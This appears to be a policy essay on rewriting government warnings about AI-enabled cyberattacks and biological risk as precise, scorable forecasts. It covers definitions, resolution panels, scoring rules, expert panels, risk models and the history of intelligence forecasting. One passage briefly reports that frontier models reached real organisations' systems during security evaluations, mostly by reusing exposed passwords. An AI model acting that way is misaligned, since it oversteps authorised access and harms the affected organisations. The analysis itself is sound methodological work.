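In November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware would be used in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure by 2028. Martin wrote that attackers would use the malware this way, while *Britain should expect AI cyberattack in next two years, NCSC says*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, described an attack "involving" it. This small difference in wording matters less than the unclear meanings of "by 2028", "AI-powered" and "critical infrastructure", and the lack of anyone to decide whether the forecast came true.

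The deadline is the easiest part to fix. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes an attack "before 2028", which puts the deadline at the end of 2027. The headline of the NCSC press notice uses "within two years", and other readers might allow until the end of 2028. The rewritten forecast keeps two years because that is the agency's own wording, and it runs from 4 November 2026 to 3 November 2028. An attack that began before 4 November 2026 doesn't count, even if investigators discover it later.

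"AI-powered" could describe almost any modern attack if the widest reading is used, which only requires that a criminal asked a chatbot for help with the code months earlier. The narrowest reading requires the malicious program itself to consult an AI model while it runs. An intermediate reading requires a model to write, alter or direct the malicious software during the attack, either from inside the program or through an AI agent that controls it.

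The intermediate reading fits the NCSC's other views. *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the agency expects attackers to use AI mainly to speed up and scale existing techniques, not to hand whole attacks to autonomous systems, so a definition that ruled out human involvement would be too strict. The intermediate reading is also easier to verify than the widest one. Martin reports that Artex, the agent framework getting the most attention in November, and its rivals are "noisy" and so easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future frameworks may be stealthier.

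If an AI agent breaks into a hospital and a person then launches ordinary ransomware by hand, AI powered the break-in but not the malware. The rewritten warning explicitly excludes this case, because careful readers would otherwise disagree about whether it counts.

Outsiders cannot use the government's own definition of "critical infrastructure" to resolve a forecast, because the government does not publish the list of individual systems it considers critical. It counts more than a dozen sectors as national infrastructure, including health, food, water and government itself, but including every organisation in those sectors would be too broad. O'Sullivan lists recent Scottish cases that show the difficulty. Criminals stole patient data from the health board NHS Dumfries and Galloway in 2024, and a ransomware attack hit the schools network of West Lothian Council in 2025. Glasgow City Council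 took services offline after malicious activity on a supplier's servers. Most people would call the health board critical infrastructure, but they might disagree about the schools network and the supplier.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill offers a workable way to define which organisations the forecast covers. As O'Sullivan describes it, organisations under the UK's cyber rules, including Scottish health boards, would have 24 hours to tell the NCSC about a significant incident. The rules would also extend to critical suppliers, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. The rewritten forecast uses the Bill's categories as they stood on 3 November 2026, whether or not Parliament passes the Bill. If the categories changed with the law, the forecast would become more likely to come true each time Parliament added a sector.

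Someone must also decide whether the forecast came true. The NCSC will have the best evidence, particularly if the Bill becomes law, but it would be judging its own forecast and might have to keep the answer secret. A criminal court would be independent but far too slow. Under the rewritten warning, three people from outside the agency, named at publication, decide by majority whether a qualifying attack more likely than not took place. They may use statements by victims, police and regulators, as well as signed technical reports, but a security firm's press release is not enough by itself.

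### How the definitions change the probability

This rough example uses invented rates to show how these choices affect a forecast's probability. Suppose ransomware gangs attack ten of the chosen organisations a year, a model directs the malware in one attack in ten, and the panel can confirm half of those cases. The expected number of qualifying attacks in two years is 10 × 2 × 0.1, or 2. If attacks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻², or 86%. The expected number of confirmed attacks is 1, so the chance of at least one confirmed attack is 63%.

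Ten attacks a year is a plausible guess because the NCSC handled only about 50 infrastructure incidents with no known link to a state in the year to May 2026, and only some of those were ransomware. The other rows are based on assumed totals of two attacks a year on the systems that the government considers critical and 30 across whole sectors. They are also based on the assumption that attackers get some help from AI in 60% of attacks and that the malware itself queries a model in 3%. The panel can again confirm half of the cases, but only one in 50 of those in which AI helped without directing the malware.

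| Version of the forecast | Chance that it happens | Chance that the panel confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| As rewritten | 86% | 63% |
| Ends on 31 December 2027 | 69% | 44% |
| Ends on 31 December 2028 | 89% | 66% |
| Any help from AI counts | over 99% | 70% |
| The malware itself must consult a model | 45% | 26% |
| Only systems the government considers critical | 33% | 18% |
| Every organisation in the sectors | over 99% | 95% |

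These versions range from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain" on the yardstick, although the attackers behave identically in all of them. Counting any help from AI makes six times as many attacks qualify, but it barely improves the chance of confirmation, because a criminal who wrote code with a chatbot beforehand leaves almost no trace of it. The probabilities for the two end dates probably differ by more than the table shows, because the risk rises each month as attackers use AI more.

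The two columns also show how an honest forecaster could get a poor score. If an agency gave an 85% probability that an attack would happen, but the scorer counted only confirmed attacks, its expected Brier score would be 0.28. It would be 0.23 if the agency had forecast the probability of confirmation instead. The warning should give both probabilities and specify that the probability of confirmation will be scored.

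The completed record might look like this, with probabilities rounded to the nearest five percentage points except in the indicators. The confidence rating and the sizes of the changes are also illustrative.

| Field | Rewritten forecast |
|---|---|
| Event | Attackers use malicious software that an AI model writes, alters or directs during the attack to extort money from a UK critical infrastructure organisation |
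| Threshold | One attack in which the software ran on at least one of the organisation's computers and the attackers demanded payment. Nobody need have paid or lost a service. AI help before the attack, or only with the break-in, does not count |
| Population | Organisations in the categories covered by the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as of 3 November 2026 |
| Dates | 4 November 2026 to 3 November 2028; verdict on 30 April 2029 |
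| Probability | Highly likely (85%) to happen; likely (65%) that the panel confirms it, which is the forecast to score |
| Analytic confidence | Moderate. Evidence that attackers use AI agents is good, but evidence on how often investigators find the traces is poor |
| Assumptions | Criminals can still obtain models able to direct an attack. If the panel finds that they lost this access before 2028, 40% replaces 65% |
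| Resolution source | The panel; if it cannot sit, a university department named at publication |
| Indicators | Up to 70% if an open-weight model solves AISI's Zero Energy test by 30 June 2027; down to 53% if none does |
| Next update | 3 May 2027 |

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, KBY Technologies reports, so the indicator should give a result well before the deadline. If the panel finds too little evidence, it records "not confirmed". This counts as a failure for the 65% forecast but doesn't prove that no attack took place.

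A rewritten NCSC warning may not match the agency's own forecast, because the analyst who wrote the original may have had a wider or narrower event in mind. An outsider who rewrites a warning should therefore publish the result as a separate forecast and not use it to score the original. Only the agency can say which event it meant, and it can do so in a few minutes when it publishes the warning.

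### A trend as a measured quantity

Some warnings are about how much of something there will be, and a single yes-or-no event fits them badly. For example, in the November speech that Martin reported, Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. Making that warning checkable requires a count that somebody else already publishes. The ICO's quarterly count of cyber incidents is suitable because organisations have a legal duty to report and the regulator did not make the forecast. The highest quarterly count on record is 1,371, for July to September 2026.

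The rewritten forecast could read: "The ICO will record about 1,500 cyber incidents from January to March 2027, with an 80% chance that the number is between 1,070 and 2,100." The median is 1,500, so the agency thinks the number is equally likely to be above or below that. It also thinks there is a 10% chance that the number will be under 1,070 and a 10% chance that it will be over 2,100. These figures are also illustrative.

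Readers can learn more from this forecast than from a single probability. If the agency's uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, on which doubling is as likely as halving, the forecast implies a 63% chance of a new record and a 14% chance of more than 2,000 incidents. A company that would hire extra staff only if there were more than 2,000 incidents can use the second figure. "Unprecedented" also now means anything above 1,371 incidents.

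A scorer can check whether about eight in ten such intervals contain the true number, but an agency could pass that check by making eight intervals very wide and two very narrow. The interval score discourages this. For an 80% interval, the score is the interval's width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The interval above is 1,030 wide, so it scores 1,030 if the ICO records 1,800 incidents and 3,030 if the ICO records 2,300. A forecaster who gave a range of 300 to 5,000 would score 4,700 in both cases.

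The author also has to specify which count will be used to score the forecast. Regulators revise their figures and move cases between categories, so the forecast should use the first published total for all cyber incidents. If the law changes what organisations must report, the agency should void the forecast, since a rise would then be little evidence that incidents had increased.

The count does not show what AI contributed. Horne's explanation was that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at great scale. Testing that would require a second figure, such as the share of incidents in which investigators find an AI agent. The ICO publishes no such figure. The NCSC could compile one from its own cases, and its November announcement of a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September suggests that it already keeps some record. Until it publishes a baseline, an honest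 author would forecast only the total and give the cause as an explanation in the text.

### A biological warning as three linked forecasts

Warnings about biology need different treatment, because the harm is rare and the details are dangerous. A typical warning is that AI models could help novices make biological weapons. It combines a claim about what models can do, a suggestion that someone will try, and a fear about what would follow. The table separates these three parts, using invented probabilities.

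| Forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | If a randomised trial with at least 640 novices reports by the end of 2028, those with AI will complete a harmless set of laboratory tasks significantly more often than those without | 40% |
| Attempt | Prosecutors in a G7 country charge someone with trying to obtain or make a biological weapon before the end of 2028, and say that the person sought an AI model's help with it | 10% if the trial finds an effect, 4% if it does not |
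| Harm | An attempt of this kind injures or kills someone other than the person responsible | 5% of attempts if the trial finds an effect, 1% if it does not |

The trial has to be that large to be informative. In the study by Hong and colleagues, about 6.6% of novices without AI completed the core tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part. Without a minimum size, a trial could find no effect because it was too small, and that result would settle the capability forecast.

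Readers can calculate the other probabilities from these links. The chance of an attempt is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 4%, or 6.4%. The chance of harm is 0.4 × 10% × 5% + 0.6 × 4% × 1%, or about 0.2%. If the trial finds an effect, the chance of harm rises to 0.5%. Nobody could test the 0.2% directly, but the trial could show, years before any attack, that the agency was wrong about capability. If no suitable trial results are published, the agency drops the capability forecast but still scores the 6.4%. Since prosecutors may take a long time to bring charges, the agency should wait until the end of 2030 to judge whether an attempt occurred.

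The agency can do all of this without naming an organism, a technique or the stage at which novices fail. The researchers can keep the task list private, since a scorer needs only the completion rates. The attempt forecast depends on a legal charge, so it can also be resolved without a technical description.

The trial is still an imperfect stand-in for the ability to cause harm. Someone who succeeds at harmless tasks may still be unable to make a weapon, and a determined attacker may persist longer than a volunteer. The agency should state these limits next to the forecast, or readers will treat a positive result as proof of the whole warning.

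### Splitting a broad judgement

Broad judgements are worth keeping because a board member can understand them faster than a list of statistics. The NCSC wrote in its 2026 review, for example, that AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks. ODNI wants a product with several judgements to open with a main message drawn from all of them. The broad judgement can be that message, with scorable questions printed underneath.

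The author writes the questions by listing every part of the judgement and finding at least one observable consequence of each. The NCSC's judgement has five parts, including the claim that AI is unlikely to "fundamentally change the goals" of hostile actors and the claim, implied throughout, that AI causes the predicted effects.

| Part | Question for 2027, compared with 2026 |
|---|---|
| Speed | Will the median time from a security fix to the first known attack fall, for a fixed sample of internet-facing products? |
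| Scale | Will the ICO record more cyber incidents? |
| Efficiency | Will the median ransomware gang name more victims a month on its website, by a named tracker's count? |
| Goals | Will extortion and espionage make up at least as large a share of the incidents that the NCSC supports? |
| AI's role | Will the NCSC find AI agents in a larger share of those incidents? |

Each question gets its own probability and its own score. The question on efficiency is the weakest, since a gang that names more victims may have recruited more people or started to lie.

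The agency can then test whether the five questions represent the broad judgement. It can write eight short descriptions of how 2027 might turn out, ask some informed readers whether the judgement came true in each, and ask others to answer the questions for each. If the first group says the judgement came true in a case where four of the five answers are "no", the questions are missing whatever convinced those readers. A quicker check is to show a colleague only the questions and ask what they are about. If the colleague says "ransomware", the questions don't convey the part of the judgement about states.

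The probabilities also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose the agency gives the broad judgement a probability of 85% and the question on scale, whether recorded incidents will rise, 50%. Its analysts think the judgement has a 95% chance of being right if incidents rise and a 60% chance if they do not. Those figures imply a probability of 77.5% for the judgement (0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60%), not 85%. The agency has to change one of its numbers, and discussing which one to change may be more useful than the result.

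Even a representative set of questions doesn't give the broad judgement a score, because three correct answers out of five do not make it 60% true. But the agency can say at publication what would lead it to withdraw the judgement, such as no increase in speed, scale or efficiency.

### Faults to look for before publication

The best way to find a technicality is to ask a colleague for the least impressive event that would still count. Suppose the question is whether an AI agent will break into a real organisation's systems without human direction. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Those incidents would make the answer "yes", although no attacker was involved. Adding "in a deliberate attack" to the question excludes them.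 The colleague should also look for the most alarming event that would *not* count, which for the ransomware forecast might be an agent shutting down a power grid without demanding money.

Before adopting a measure, the forecaster should ask whether it could change a great deal while the threat stayed the same. Measures that are tempting because someone already tracks them can fail this test. KBY Technologies reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's test at a median cost of $168. A forecast that this cost will fall below $50 would be simple to resolve and might well come true, but AISI's network had no defenders responding, so a lower cost there would be weak evidence about attacks on companies that have defenders. The number of news reports of "AI-powered" attacks is a worse proxy because it depends on what editors find interesting.

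A forecast is hard to check if its deadline is open-ended or relative. The NCSC wrote in 2024 that one trend would continue "to 2025 and beyond", which sets no end date. A relative date moves whenever somebody repeats it, so a newspaper that writes "within two years" in March 2027 has extended the ransomware forecast to March 2029. Repetition can also make one forecast look like several. EconoTimes notes that on 8 July 2026 the government repeated in a parliamentary answer the NCSC's view about attacks on old infrastructure technology, which Horne had given in his June lecture. A calendar date prevents the first two problems, and a reference number for each forecast prevents the third. If no AI-powered ransomware attack has occurred by November 2028, the agency should record the miss before it predicts one for 2030.

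A question can also reveal what an agency knows, for example by naming a particular gang and tool. So can a change in probability. If a forecast jumps from 30% to 80% in a week without public news, an attacker can infer that the agency has found something. An agency can reduce this risk by asking the same question about every sector and updating all the answers on fixed dates. A fixed schedule is too slow for an emergency, though, so an agency that learns of an imminent attack should warn the target privately at once.

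### When the public version should contain less

Agencies have good reason to remove detail from a published forecast when the detail would expose a source, help an attacker, or identify a victim during an investigation. Fear of being seen to be wrong is not a good reason, and neither is wanting to keep a definition flexible.

If the public version describes a broader event, it needs its own probability. Suppose the internal forecast gives a 30% chance of an attack on a particular water company. The public version might refer to an attack on any company in the sector, which could have a 70% chance. Publishing 30% for the broader event would understate the risk to the sector, while publishing 70% with a description that readers could trace to the one company would overstate the risk to that company. Both versions should keep a closing date and a probability, since these rarely endanger a source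 by themselves.

An agency can remove detail from the public version of a forecast and still be held to the full version. It could deposit the full version with a body cleared to read it, such as Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which would later report whether the forecast came true. It could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. If the agency releases the text years later, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text is unchanged. The agency should add a long random string to the text before computing the code, because an adversary could otherwise guess likely sentences and test each one.

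With a hash alone, an agency could lodge ten contradictory forecasts and later reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, the agency would have to number every sealed forecast, publish the full list of numbers and due dates, and account for each forecast when it falls due. For some, it may be able to release only the probability and the outcome. Those are enough to calculate a Brier score, though the public would have to trust whoever checked the outcome.

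## Arriving at the probability and keeping the record

An agency that adopts the ten-field format still has to choose a number for the probability field. Few kinds of AI-enabled attack have a long enough history for the agency to estimate their probability by counting past cases. It can instead ask a panel of people for estimates, model the steps that lead to the harm, or take estimates from language models. None of these methods has much of a track record on AI threats, so the agency should note how it reached each number and check later which method did best.

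### Panels of experts and forecasters

A panel organiser writes precise questions, collects a probability from each member separately, and usually reports the median. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, has run several panels on AI. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports on one with 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. The panel was asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000.

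The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median expert forecast of 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The forecast for the influenza scenario fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to get round and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

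Nobody can score a 0.3% forecast from one year's outcome, but the panel also predicted when AI would pass the virology test. Most members expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

By the panel's own figures, the risk should then have been about 1.5%. But later that year, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 other forecasters and experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The two panels had different members, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. Still, an agency that publishes a conditional forecast should ask the same people again once the condition holds.

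Parry and colleagues also asked their panel to predict the results of the trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI models. The table shows the predicted and actual shares of novices who completed all the core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Median of the whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
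| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial was small, but large enough to count against these forecasts. If the true rate with AI had been 16%, four or fewer successes in that group would have happened less than one time in 200. The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, though, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that in an earlier FRI tournament with 169 participants, superforecasters and experts did equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. An agency therefore has little reason to rely on only one of the two groups.

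Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's test scores, at least in security and biology. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores that might bring scrutiny. The biology panel, however, overestimated what novices could do with the models. An agency that predicts real-world harm from a test score could make both errors in one forecast.

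A median can also hide wide disagreement within a panel. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial's result, 26 people lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Forecasts of the risk under various possible future trial results also converged after members saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Members may have learned something, or they may only have moved towards the group.

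The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel in May and June 2026, reports that the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly to 2030, and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. The FBI's 2026 total will be known soon, long before anyone can say which condition held. If the total is $28 billion, it will be above one forecast and below the other. An agency that wants to learn from next year's figure should also ask for an unconditional forecast.

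### Models that break the risk into steps

An analyst can calculate the final probability from estimates of its components instead of asking for it directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps for doing this.

1. Choose a scenario, defined by an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Split it into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, and the damage from a success.
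3. Estimate each quantity as it would be with little or no AI.
4. Choose evidence of AI's ability that somebody can measure, such as a benchmark score.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by computer, drawing thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to get a range for the total.

Suppose 20 gangs each make ten attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of gangs to 25, the attempts per gang to 16 and the success rate to 6%, the expected damage rises to $48 million. An analyst who looked only at the success rate would report a 20% increase in risk, even though the expected damage more than doubled.

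The method produces claims such as "above this benchmark score, annual damage will probably exceed $1 billion", which a regulator can compare with a limit. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm from AI to check such models against. They argue that a numerical model is at least open to checking, since a predicted tenfold rise in damage would be easy to question if recorded losses barely changed.

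There is even less evidence for modeling catastrophes. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page lists a July 2026 study by van der Merwe of catastrophic attacks on the US power grid. Such an attack would leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week, some 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyber attack on a grid has caused. Past attacks can inform estimates of how intruders get in, but not of how a failure of that size would unfold.

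Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked uncertain facts in which each fact has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. Suppose attackers use AI in 40% of phishing campaigns, and campaigns succeed 6% of the time with AI and 3% without it. The overall success rate is 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 3%, or 4.2%. The network also gives the probability of a cause when the effect is known. If a campaign succeeded, the probability that it used AI is (0.4 × 6%) ÷ 4.2%, or 57%. When new evidence changes one number, the computer updates every number that depends on it.

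Jackson and colleagues want companies to estimate risk with this kind of network and set limits on it, as well as on what a model can do in a test. They illustrate the approach with phishing but don't propose a particular limit. The approach is hard to put into practice because it needs so many estimates. A fact with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Nobody will have data for most combinations, so experts or language models will have to supply those probabilities.

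### Estimates from language models

Risk analysts often collect expert estimates with the Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts separately give estimates with reasons, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and revise their estimates. Three rounds typically take three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts with five copies of a language model, each given a different expert persona. Another copy summarised the answers between rounds.

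To test the estimates, they took published results of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one result at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. With the two leading models they used, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the visible results. The correlation between estimates and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98.

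These results are impressive, but the models were estimating benchmark scores, not the success of real attacks. Estimating a missing score from those of similar agents is much easier than predicting what a criminal will do to a defended company. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent shown to the panel, which is the situation forecasters of AI progress usually face. The test also used a single round, so it provides little evidence about whether the discussion helps.

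The models were also overconfident. The ranges they called plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz also found that their panels agreed with human experts on most quantities in three earlier studies. This agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, because human panels can be badly wrong, as the biology trial showed, and a model trained on experts' writing may repeat their mistakes.

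For now, the safest use of the models may be to check whether a question is ambiguous. In one of the three studies, on ransomware, the models' answers differed from the human panel's. Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasoning, found that the question was ambiguous, and got consistent estimates after rewording it. An agency could run the same check in an afternoon before asking experts.

### How errors multiply

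Suppose an agency wants to estimate the chance that a criminal group will use an AI agent to shut down a regional water company next year. It estimates a 40% chance that a group tries, a 30% chance that an attempt gets into the company's systems, and a 20% chance that an intruder stops the supply. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. The other rows of the table show how the result changes if every estimate was somewhat too high or too low.

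| | Attempt | Break-in | Shutdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each a fifth lower | 32% | 24% | 16% | 1.2% |
| Agency's estimates | 40% | 30% | 20% | 2.4% |
| Each a quarter higher | 50% | 37.5% | 25% | 4.7% |

Few experts would claim to know whether the chance of a break-in is 24% or 37.5%, yet differences of that size at every step make the result in the last row almost four times as high as in the first. With six steps instead of three, it would be almost fifteen times as high. Independent errors partly cancel out, so if each of three estimates is typically wrong by a factor of 1.25, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.5. But estimates of AI-enabled attacks often share an assumption about how good the models will be, and an error in that assumption makes all the estimates wrong in the same direction.

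Multiplying average probabilities also gives the wrong answer when the averages hide a connection between the steps. Suppose half of the groups are skilled, with a 50% chance of getting in and a 35% chance of then stopping the supply. The other half have chances of 10% and 5%. The averages are still 30% and 20%, but most of the groups that get in are skilled, so the true chance of a shutdown is 3.6% rather than the 2.4% that the averages give.

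An agency can catch some of these errors by estimating the probability in two ways, with the model and with a panel that hasn't seen it. If the panel estimates 8% and the model gives 2.4%, the analysts should find out which step explains the difference before they publish either figure. They should also publish the range, because a water company that would pay for extra protection at 3% needs to know that the estimate could easily be above or below that.

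### Keeping the record

Before each forecast is published, someone other than the author copies it into a log, with the date, exact wording, probability, resolution criteria and the method that produced the number. If the agency revises a forecast, it adds a new entry and leaves the old one unchanged.

The criteria must not change after the forecast is published, because borderline cases soon arise. FRI's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. FRI did not count this because the models had already been released. Someone writing the criteria a week later could have decided whether the event counted by changing a few words.

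When a forecast falls due, people who neither wrote it nor manage its author should judge whether the event occurred, ideally without seeing the probability. The agency can then calculate scores each year, but should judge its performance on all the forecasts scored so far. At 20 scorable forecasts a year, it will take more than two years to reach the 48 needed to detect a serious fault in the earlier example. Because the log records the method used for each forecast, the agency can eventually compare forecasts from panels with those from models.

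Analysts should get their own results back, with the reasons they gave at the time. Otherwise an analyst who was right by luck will repeat the same reasoning with more confidence.

### What calibration training does

Training is quicker than waiting two years for results. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial online course on 70 Canadian analysts. The course takes three to four hours and includes repeated quizzes with feedback. It teaches analysts to imagine that their answer is wrong and explain why, and to compare a bet on their own answer with a bet at known odds. An analyst who would rather bet on a wheel with a 90% chance of winning than on her own 90% range should widen the range.

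Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger, saying how sure they were, and gave 90% confidence ranges for the populations of 20 cities. Their ranges were too narrow at first and improved after training. They were underconfident on the true-or-false questions before training and became more so afterward. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident in general, but not better at knowing when they were right.

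That is a poor remedy for a unit like the Canadian one that Mandel and Barnes audited, whose forecasts were already too cautious. The study had no untrained comparison group, and because most analysts took the second test within days, it cannot show how long the effect lasts. City populations are also very different from cyber threats. Kelly and Mandel point out that weather forecasters, who have excellent calibration, get prompt feedback on their real forecasts, which analysts seldom do. An agency should probably check its own record to see which way its analysts err before it buys a course.

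### The Defense Intelligence Agency's percentages

American military intelligence tried publishing percentages fifty years ago. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the trial to complaints from senior Pentagon readers, especially Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Ellsworth, about phrases such as "it is believed". Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who took over the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in May 1976, also wondered why analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did.

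In January 1976 the DIA began adding two ratings to judgements in some of its reports. A percentage gave the probability that the judgement was right, and a letter from A to C gave the analyst's confidence in the sources. At the end of the trial, the agency surveyed 750 readers of one series, and only 128 replied. A majority of them liked the percentages, which they said made them more confident in the DIA's judgements, but few liked the letters. A majority of 128 could be as few as 65 people, or 9% of those asked, so the survey was only a limited endorsement of the percentages.

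In July the DIA dropped the letters and began giving percentages for all major judgements in that series. It also had courses developed to teach analysts and their supervisors how to assess probabilities. The practice lasted until at least August 1977, and probably about two years longer in some form.

Several analysts objected that a percentage could make a hunch look precise. Don Mathis, who wrote reports for the series, told Marchio that percentages "did not always work well", partly because some analysts had too little training and nobody consistently tracked whether the judgements were right. Customers outside the Pentagon were indifferent. None of the 97 producers and readers of intelligence interviewed for a 1977 study mentioned the experiments with numbers as an example to follow.

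Marchio found no definitive explanation for the end of the practice, but thinks the departure of its sponsors was among the most important reasons. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. The next director, Eugene Tighe, had already doubted that explicit statements of uncertainty were feasible or useful. The lack of a record of accuracy probably made this worse, because the remaining supporters could show that some readers liked the percentages but not that the percentages were accurate.

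### The Canadian unit's private numbers

By contrast, Alan Barnes's division in Ottawa tracked the outcomes of its forecasts but removed the numbers beside its probability words before reports went to clients. Mandel wrote in Policy Options that the numbers reminded analysts what their words were supposed to mean and made it possible to measure accuracy later.

Barnes had begun comparing the forecasts with events as a form of quality control before he met Mandel. The research began later, when Mandel pointed out that the division had already created the conditions for a proper study and offered to do the statistics. Starting the practice had therefore required only a manager who insisted on the numbers and someone to look up what had happened.

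Clients still had to interpret the words, so they gained less from this arrangement than the analysts did. The practice also depended on one committed manager, as the DIA's had on a few. But the Canadian division left a record of more than 1,500 scored forecasts, whereas the DIA left a reader survey.

Mandel draws a distinction, relevant to most agencies today, between holding analysts accountable for how they work, as under rules such as ICD 203, and for whether they were right, as in the Canadian record. An agency can do both, and could improve on the Canadian practice by printing the numerical probabilities too.

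### Forecasting platforms inside government

Governments have also built websites where officials forecast the same questions and a computer combines their answers. The US intelligence agencies' classified prediction market opened in 2010 and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Researchers found it more accurate than written reports, but one insider estimated that analysts cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports in its lifetime. Its funding ended in 2020.

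For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals about why this happened. Sixty percent described bureaucratic obstacles, such as analysts having no professional reason to use the market and no office being responsible for it. Fifty-six percent mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and 48% thought people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% said the platform was hard to use.

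In 2021 the National Intelligence Council announced that it would try again. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists its new platform, INFER, as under development. INFER became a public site that supported US policymaking, and RAND took it over (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). That programme has now closed too. According to its archive, 3,433 people made about 201,000 forecasts, and the site scored 298 of its 409 questions.

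The British government opened its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. A year later, 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, and the platform had about 200 regular participants each month, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). Ciocca and colleagues called it a success in 2022, but it is unclear from public sources whether it still operates.

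One archived question shows what such a site can add to official warnings about AI. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical infrastructure in the G20 countries before 1 July 2026. The organisers listed the countries, the sectors, the bodies whose attribution would count, and examples of significant disruption, such as a two-hour outage. Credible reports that called the attack "AI-assisted" were enough to establish AI's role. The crowd's final forecast was 4%, and no qualifying attack occurred.

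That forecast has a Brier score of 0.0016, but it was made at the end of the period. The crowd's first forecasts, from December 2025, would be a fairer test. The question is still a better model for a threat forecast than most statements in official forecasts, because an outside reader can see why the answer was no.

Supporters now tend to present forecasting as a complement to established analytic methods, as Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) do in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*. An agency could post a draft forecast as a question for a crowd of forecasters and ask the draft's author to explain any large disagreement with them. Most of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed favoured such a rule, though some feared that analysts would treat it as a formality.

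### Cost, secrecy and embarrassment

Keeping score takes time, which Mandel thinks is one reason intelligence organisations rarely do it. A rough calculation suggests that the workload is manageable. If an agency makes 100 scorable forecasts a year and two people each spend three hours on every outcome, the work takes 600 hours, or about a third of one person's working year. An agency with less time could score only its key judgements. Panels and detailed risk models take much more work, and make sense mainly for forecasts that will guide large amounts of spending.

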